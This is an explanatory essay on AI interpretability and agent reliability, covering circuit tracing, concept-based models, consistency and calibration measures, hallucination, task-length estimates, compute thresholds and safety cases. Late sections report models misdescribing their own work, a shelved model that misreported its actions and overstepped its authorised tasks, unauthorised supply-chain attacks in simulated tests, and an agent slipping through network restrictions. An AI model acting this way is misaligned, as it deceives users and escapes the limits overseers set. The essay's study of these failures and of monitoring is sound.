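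In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing and applied it to its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the model with a larger set of features that are easier to interpret, then traced which features influenced one another as the model produced an answer. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the size of the sum while another determined its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the usual school method of carrying the one, so a model that answers correctly can still give a wrong account of how it got the answer.

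The researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each successful case explains only one prompt, and finding out whether the model uses the same circuit elsewhere takes further work.

Simon and colleagues say the field is still largely qualitative. Much of its work relies on the assumptions that features are directions in the network's vectors, that circuits occupy particular parts of the network, that few features are active at once, and that complex computations are made up of simpler ones. Nobody has established when these assumptions hold. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to define a feature.

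Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, object to explaining models only after training. For example, if a small classifier can read a fact from a network's internal vectors, that doesn't show that the network uses the fact. Their company, Guide Labs, instead trained a model, Steerling-8B, to use concepts that people can name.

Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens of text, which the researchers labelled with over 33,000 concepts. Just before the output layer, a module divides the model's internal vector into three parts: named concepts, unnamed concepts learned during training, and a remainder. The output layer only multiplies and adds, so each possible token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these parts. A user can see which named concepts raised a token's score, and can strengthen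 or suppress individual concepts.

This design seems to reduce performance only slightly. Steerling-8B's average test score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of compute, and conclude that it reduces performance by a small amount that doesn't change with scale.

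Their curves support this only loosely. The module made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and 4% in Steerling-8B, so it held the small models back most and made the improvement with scale look steeper. In ordinary next-token models, adding it lowered the fitted irreducible loss from 1.86 nats to 1.19, even though the text was the same. The irreducible loss should depend on the text, so this drop probably reflects the fit more than the module. Extrapolating from the small models gave a loss of 2.61 nats for Steerling-8B, and the measured loss was 2.72.

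The measures of interpretability improved with compute. In Steerling-8B, the concept module supplied 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to the output scores. This figure includes unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one, so it doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour people can understand. The researchers kept the remainder because the model was worse without it, even though removing it would automatically have raised the figure to 100%. The module also explains only the last step. It doesn't show how the ordinary stack of transformer layers determines which concepts are active.

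The available figures for how much an explanation covers measure different things.

| Network | Quantity measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer, addition on a 113-hour clock | Variation in output scores that five cosine waves account for | 95% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts for which circuit tracing satisfied the researchers | About 25% |
| Steerling-8B | Size of the score contributions from named and unnamed concepts | 87.6% |

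None of the figures for the two language models measures how often an explanation would correctly predict what the model does on new inputs.

### Whether a theory is possible

Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is already forming. They expect it to resemble mechanics in physics, with exact solutions for simple cases and laws for averages over many parts. One of their examples is the learning rate. With the usual settings, the best learning rate falls as networks get wider, so developers would have to search for it again at each size. Theorists worked out how to adjust the settings for width so that the best rate stays nearly the same, which lets developers find it on a small network and use it on a large one.

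This is a success for theory, and it saves a lot of compute. Developers can use it to train a network well, but not to predict what the network will compute afterwards. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of large language models to be hard to develop, and note that no existing theory reliably predicts the exponents of the scaling laws in realistic conditions. Their theory is meant to describe averages and leave out most of the detail.

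They also point to signs that different networks often learn similar internal representations, which would let researchers apply an explanation of one model to others. How similar the representations look depends on the comparison method.

A large trained model may have no short description. Morris and colleagues estimate that a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. If it uses that capacity for unrelated facts and exceptions, a complete account of its behaviour can't be much shorter than 29 billion bits. Many tasks also seem impossible to reduce to short rules. Simon and colleagues themselves invite readers to write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats using the pixels of a photograph. People train networks for such tasks because nobody can write the formula.

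This argument is convincing against a complete description, but people seldom need one. An account of how a model stores and retrieves facts could be short because it wouldn't have to list the facts, just as a library catalogue helps readers find any book without containing the books. The argument also doesn't show that any particular ability is complicated, because a computation can look complicated until someone describes it in the right terms.

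*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) gives an example. Networks can learn to multiply on a clock as well as add, but earlier researchers found that the multiplying networks seemed to use every possible frequency, with no simple pattern. They got this result because they had used a mathematical tool suited to addition. If the clock has a prime number of hours, every number except zero is a power of one particular number. On a 7-hour clock, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so multiplying 2 by 6 means adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5. The paper arranged the numbers by exponent and found that the network used only a few frequencies and multiplied by adding on a circle.

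Finding this description required knowing the mathematics of the task beforehand. Nobody has a comparable theory of writing a persuasive letter or judging whether a request is harmful. I therefore expect researchers to find short laws for training and average performance, and short explanations of some abilities, well before they have a theory that predicts how a model will respond to an unusual request.

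### Engineers who rely on what they cannot explain

One could reasonably object that none of this matters much in practice. People built steam engines before thermodynamics explained them, and developed aeroplanes largely by trial and error. Simon and colleagues use both examples to argue that theory often follows technology and then improves it. Users of a language model likewise don't need to know how it adds, as long as the sums are right.

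The objection is right that a machine can be useful before anyone can explain it. But without an explanation, engineers need another reason to expect the machine to work tomorrow, usually that it has worked under similar conditions. A few measurable quantities, such as pressure and temperature, largely define similar conditions for an engine, but it is often unclear which inputs count as similar for a language model. GPT-4o's answers to general questions changed after it was trained on insecure code, and a test of its programming would not have revealed the change. The clock networks are an exception because researchers can test every possible sum. For a model that accepts any text, researchers must choose tests without knowing which differences between inputs affect its output.

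## What the gap means for reliability

People who rely on a language model need to know more than how often it succeeds. An airline that uses one to handle refunds also needs to know whether the same request would get the same answer tomorrow, whether different wording would change the answer, whether anyone can predict which requests will go wrong, and how much a mistake could cost. These questions matter most for agents, which are language models that can take actions through tools such as a web browser or a booking system.

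Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why this definition doesn't yet work for agents. It requires a clear definition of failure, but it's unclear whether an agent has failed if it reaches the right result by breaking a rule. It also requires knowing what the system will encounter, and an agent may encounter any web page or request. The paper instead measures four parts of reliability, taken from safety practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

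| Part | Meaning | Main measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeating a task gives the same result | Several runs of each task |
| Robustness | Rewording, tool faults and new data formats do little damage | Accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | The agent's confidence shows when it is likely to fail | Stated confidence compared with results |
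| Safety | Failures do limited harm | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious this is |

### Equal loss, unequal reliability

The average loss doesn't measure any of these directly. Suppose two models each answer two questions with a single token. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 50% on both questions. Model B gives it 99% on one and 25.25% on the other. Since 0.99 × 0.2525 is about 0.5 × 0.5, both have an average loss of about 0.69 nats per token. If a program picks answers according to these probabilities, model A is right about half the time on both questions, while model B is almost always right on one and right about a quarter of the time on the other.

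Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference by outcome consistency, the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Model A scores 0 and model B scores 0.60.

The loss is more closely related to calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A model lowers its loss by giving a probability of 70% to continuations that occur 70% of the time. But this calibration applies to the next token of an existing text, while a user wants to know whether a whole answer or a series of 50 actions is right. Post-training can also undo this calibration. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on exam questions before post-training and much less so afterwards.

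Measuring robustness requires comparing a model's answers to two wordings of the same question, and the loss, which is an average over a test text, doesn't do that. The loss also doesn't measure how harmful an error is, so a wrong digit in a refund counts the same as a wrong comma if the model gave the correct token the same probability in both cases.

### Measurements of agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used τ-bench, in which the agent deals with customers of a simulated airline, and 165 tasks from a larger test called GAIA, which involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. They repeated each task, reworded the instructions, introduced tool faults and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were.

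Accuracy rose steadily over these two years, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and very little on GAIA. The next table compares an early and a recent model on τ-bench, using scores from the *Claude 3 Haiku* and *GPT-5.2* pages of the Princeton team's online tracker.

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% |
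| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Tasks with no rule broken | 36% | 95% |
| Overall reliability (without safety) | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Accuracy almost tripled while consistency barely changed. Both consistency scores mean that repeated attempts gave mixed results on roughly a quarter of the tasks. Claude 3 Haiku failed most of the other tasks every time, so its consistency was not useful.

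Discrimination is the probability that an agent was more confident about a task it completed than about one it failed. A coin toss would score 0.5, so GPT-5.2's confidence was little help in identifying its failures. An agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks it will fail.

The overall score makes progress look slower than it was. It averages consistency, predictability and robustness but excludes safety, which improved a lot. A weak agent can also start near the top on robustness because it has little accuracy to lose. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety separate because an average can hide rare disasters. They found that wrong charges and refunds remained the most common safety violation.

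Of the individual measures, calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Princeton's *Key Findings* attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a problem, which is plausible, but the experiments didn't test this explanation. Consistency also depends on the task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an accuracy of 79.5% and a consistency of 0.84 on one of the two sets of tasks, and 62.8% and 0.61 on the other.

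These results come from one agent program per set of tasks, and a language model judged the rule violations. The τ-bench results cover only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. On the full set, agents looked worse calibrated than they were because errors in the answer key caused some of their correct answers to be marked wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy, because two agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. A model that is always right is also consistent, but they note that current agents are far from always right. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while another has an 80% chance of success on every task. The chance that five runs of a randomly chosen task all succeed is 80% for the first and 33% for the second. Once a company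 has found the tasks the first agent fails, it can give them to a person, but it can't do this for the second agent, which can fail on any task.

### Mistakes on easy questions

Earlier research reached a more pessimistic conclusion about scale. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions, ordered by how hard people find them. Larger models with more post-training gave more correct answers, but they still made mistakes on easy questions. They also declined to answer much less often, giving plausible wrong answers instead.

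A made-up example shows how a model can become more accurate and less reliable at once.

| Out of 100 questions | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 30 | 60 |
| Declined | 55 | 5 |
| Wrong | 15 | 35 |

The larger model gets twice as many questions right, but someone who believes every answer will also believe more than twice as many false ones. In the actual study, people checking the answers often missed the errors. Schellaert concluded in the AlphaGalileo press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that supervision by users is therefore not a solution.

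The study can't separate the effect of size from that of post-training, which may have taught the models to answer even when they didn't know the answer. It also found that larger models were less sensitive to wording, although some sensitivity remained at every level of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues later collected examples of the same problems in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, but these anecdotes don't give a failure rate. Newer models are better calibrated, which suggests that at least some of the 2024 findings resulted from how developers trained the models in the study.

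### Errors that change from run to run

People can correct a consistent error more easily than one that comes and goes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two kinds by giving models the same question, usually at least 30 times. They used the formula

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. The researchers use "incoherence" to mean the share of the error that comes from variance. A model that always chooses the same wrong option has an incoherence of 0.

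The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Long tasks are usually harder, so the researchers also compared runs of the same question or task. The longer half of the runs was more incoherent than the shorter half, with similar accuracy. This doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes the incoherence, because a model may reason for longer on runs that have already gone wrong.

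As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became less incoherent on easy exam questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose, though the researchers call this trend noisy. They also trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that searches for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks got closer to that point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

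Higher incoherence doesn't have to mean worse performance. If a model passes a test with probability p, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, so the incoherence is p. A model whose pass rate rises from 20% to 60% fails half as often, but its incoherence triples. Hägele and colleagues scored programming tasks this way. They used a different measure of error to compare model sizes, but they note that a model can also make fewer errors and become more incoherent under that measure.

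Averaging several answers reduces the variance. With o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, up to 32, while the bias stayed the same. An agent can't average actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

### Why models guess

Some confident errors follow from the training objective. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that training would lead models to produce false statements even if the training text contained none.

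If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a model can't infer it, so it gets the lowest expected loss by giving each of the 365 dates a probability of about 1/365. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but a date sampled from them will almost certainly be wrong. The model gives little probability to "I don't know", because in ordinary text a date nearly always follows the words "her birthday is".

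Models are also unreliable on facts that appear only once in the training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. More text doesn't necessarily solve this, since it repeats some of these facts but also adds new ones that appear only once.

Post-training can teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but the usual tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for declining, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than declining. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4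 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, and one with a 90% chance scores +0.6.

Some evidence suggests that developers can reduce guessing. In September 2025, researchers at Princeton compared two OpenAI models on AssistantBench, a set of web-search tasks, and found that GPT-5 guessed less often than the older o3. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show that a change in scoring caused the reduction.

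Theorems about hallucination also depend on what counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents can contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. Results in that framework therefore cover whether a model stays within its source, not whether its statements are true.

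### Success on short and long tasks

The research organisation METR rates AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured as the time a skilled person would need. In November 2025, it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, but 80% of the time only on tasks of 27 minutes. Both figures come from METR's original set of tasks. The first is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

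A simple model helps to interpret the gap. Suppose the agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of every task, whatever has happened before, and never recovers from one. Its chance of completing a task of t minutes is then

e^(−λt)

where λ is the failure rate per minute. A 50% success rate at 289 minutes gives λ = 0.693/289, or about 0.0024. Success would fall to 80% at 0.223/0.0024, which is about 93 minutes. METR's 27 minutes is less than a third of that. At 27 minutes the simple model predicts a success rate of 94%.

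A constant failure rate therefore doesn't fit METR's curve, on which the agent fails more often on short tasks than such a rate predicts. But the curve doesn't show that an agent's failure rate falls as it works on a task. The agent might instead always fail on 16% of tasks of every length, perhaps because they need a skill it lacks, and have a constant failure rate of about 0.0018 per minute on the rest. Its success rate would then be 80% on 27-minute tasks and 50% on 289-minute tasks, as METR reported.

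METR also derives both figures from a single S-shaped logistic curve rather than measuring them separately. The curve is fitted to success against the logarithm of task length, and its slope determines the gap. Errors in the estimated human times or in the scoring would flatten the curve and widen the gap.

The choice of curve matters most for someone who needs a high success rate.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve | 16% of tasks impossible |
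|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 21 minutes | 2 minutes | Never |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds | Never |

The last two rows are extrapolations. METR's two figures aren't enough to determine which column is right, or whether Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds on 99% of any kind of task. To find out, a user would have to test the model on many short tasks of the relevant kind.

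### A model that OpenAI did not release

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some internal tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, but the reports don't name them or give the scores.

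The model had improved in other ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes it as better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. A test that counts only completed tasks would have scored the change as an improvement.

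OpenAI plans to look for the cause of the deception and to use reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour. It will keep the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The pretraining loss belongs to that base model, so it would be the same for the shelved version and for a later version that OpenAI considers safe to release. OpenAI had to train and then test the model to find the problem.

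The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, when it tested the model on simulated cybersecurity tasks before release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in 29.2% of runs the model carried out an attack on the software supply chain that its instructions didn't allow. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which had fewer tests. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope and took it anyway.

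The AISI switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards for these tests and warned that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. The 29.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often the released product would do this. The comparison between models is still a warning that bad behaviour can become more common from one version to the next.

Testing worked for GPT-6.1 Astra in that OpenAI found a problem and didn't release the model. OpenAI had good reason to test for this problem, because its agents had broken into outside systems that summer. The case shows nothing about problems that nobody has thought to test for.

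### Training compute in the law

Some laws use training compute to determine which models need special attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

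There is a reasonable argument for such thresholds. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. Training on this scale is expensive, so the rules don't affect most small developers. Among models built by similar methods, those trained with more compute usually have lower loss and higher test scores.

A fixed compute threshold rests on the weak premise that training compute predicts capability well enough across different methods, and that it also predicts risk. Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same compute, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. If the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every eight months, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, a result that once took 10²⁵ FLOP will take 10²⁴ about 27 months later, or between 17 and 47 months later using their 95% interval. A fixed threshold will then miss new models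 that are as capable as those it used to cover.

Compute is even less informative about behaviour. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o give hostile answers by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples, which added almost nothing to its total training compute. Developers also count operations in different ways, and the method can determine whether a model close to the compute threshold falls above or below it.

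Both laws partly allow for these problems. In the EU, a provider can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can classify one below it as a systemic risk on other evidence. California requires a yearly review of whether its definitions need updating. Compute is a sensible way to decide which models to examine first, but finding out whether a model is dangerous still requires testing it.

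### Evidence in place of a theory

Tests alone can't establish very low failure rates. If an agent passes n tests without a failure, and the tests are a fair and independent sample of real use, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 tasks therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. The US aviation regulator aims for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which nobody could demonstrate by test flights. Aircraft engineers can calculate how failures of known parts combine, but developers of language models have no comparable calculation, so they have to use several weaker kinds of evidence together.

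A developer can train smaller versions of a model first, and test the large one at intervals during training. Both methods should reveal behaviour that grows gradually while it is still mild. They can miss abilities that appear abruptly, and tests of a base model can't reveal behaviour that post-training will introduce.

Developers can also record a forecast before each test and compare it with the result. If they give 80% intervals for 50 scores, about 40 of the scores should fall inside. If far fewer do, the developers understand the new model less well than they thought. A good record applies only to the kinds of scores they forecast, and it may no longer apply after a major change in training method.

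A company can give an agent only tasks well below the length or difficulty at which it usually fails, but the agent may still fail on some of them. Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty at which their models made no mistakes. Bridge builders use a similar margin when they design for much more than the expected load, which works because a lighter load is always safer for a bridge.

Monitoring means watching what a model does in use and stopping it when something goes wrong. Serious failures are rare, so most alarms can be false even when the monitor is accurate. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and an automatic monitor catches 95% of harmful actions but also raises an alarm for 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, and the people checking them may stop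 paying attention. An alarm also comes too late if the model has already done something it can't undo.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements for agents that act alone than for those whose work a person approves first. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision. Zhou and colleagues found that participants in their study often accepted wrong answers, which weakens this distinction.

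A safety case brings such evidence together in a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with support for each step. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to produce safety cases. For a language model, the argument is easier to make if it depends less on how the model behaves. An agent with permission only to read a database can't delete it, even if it tries. The argument then depends on the restrictions, which engineers can inspect and test like any other software. Engineers can still get the restrictions wrong. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions.
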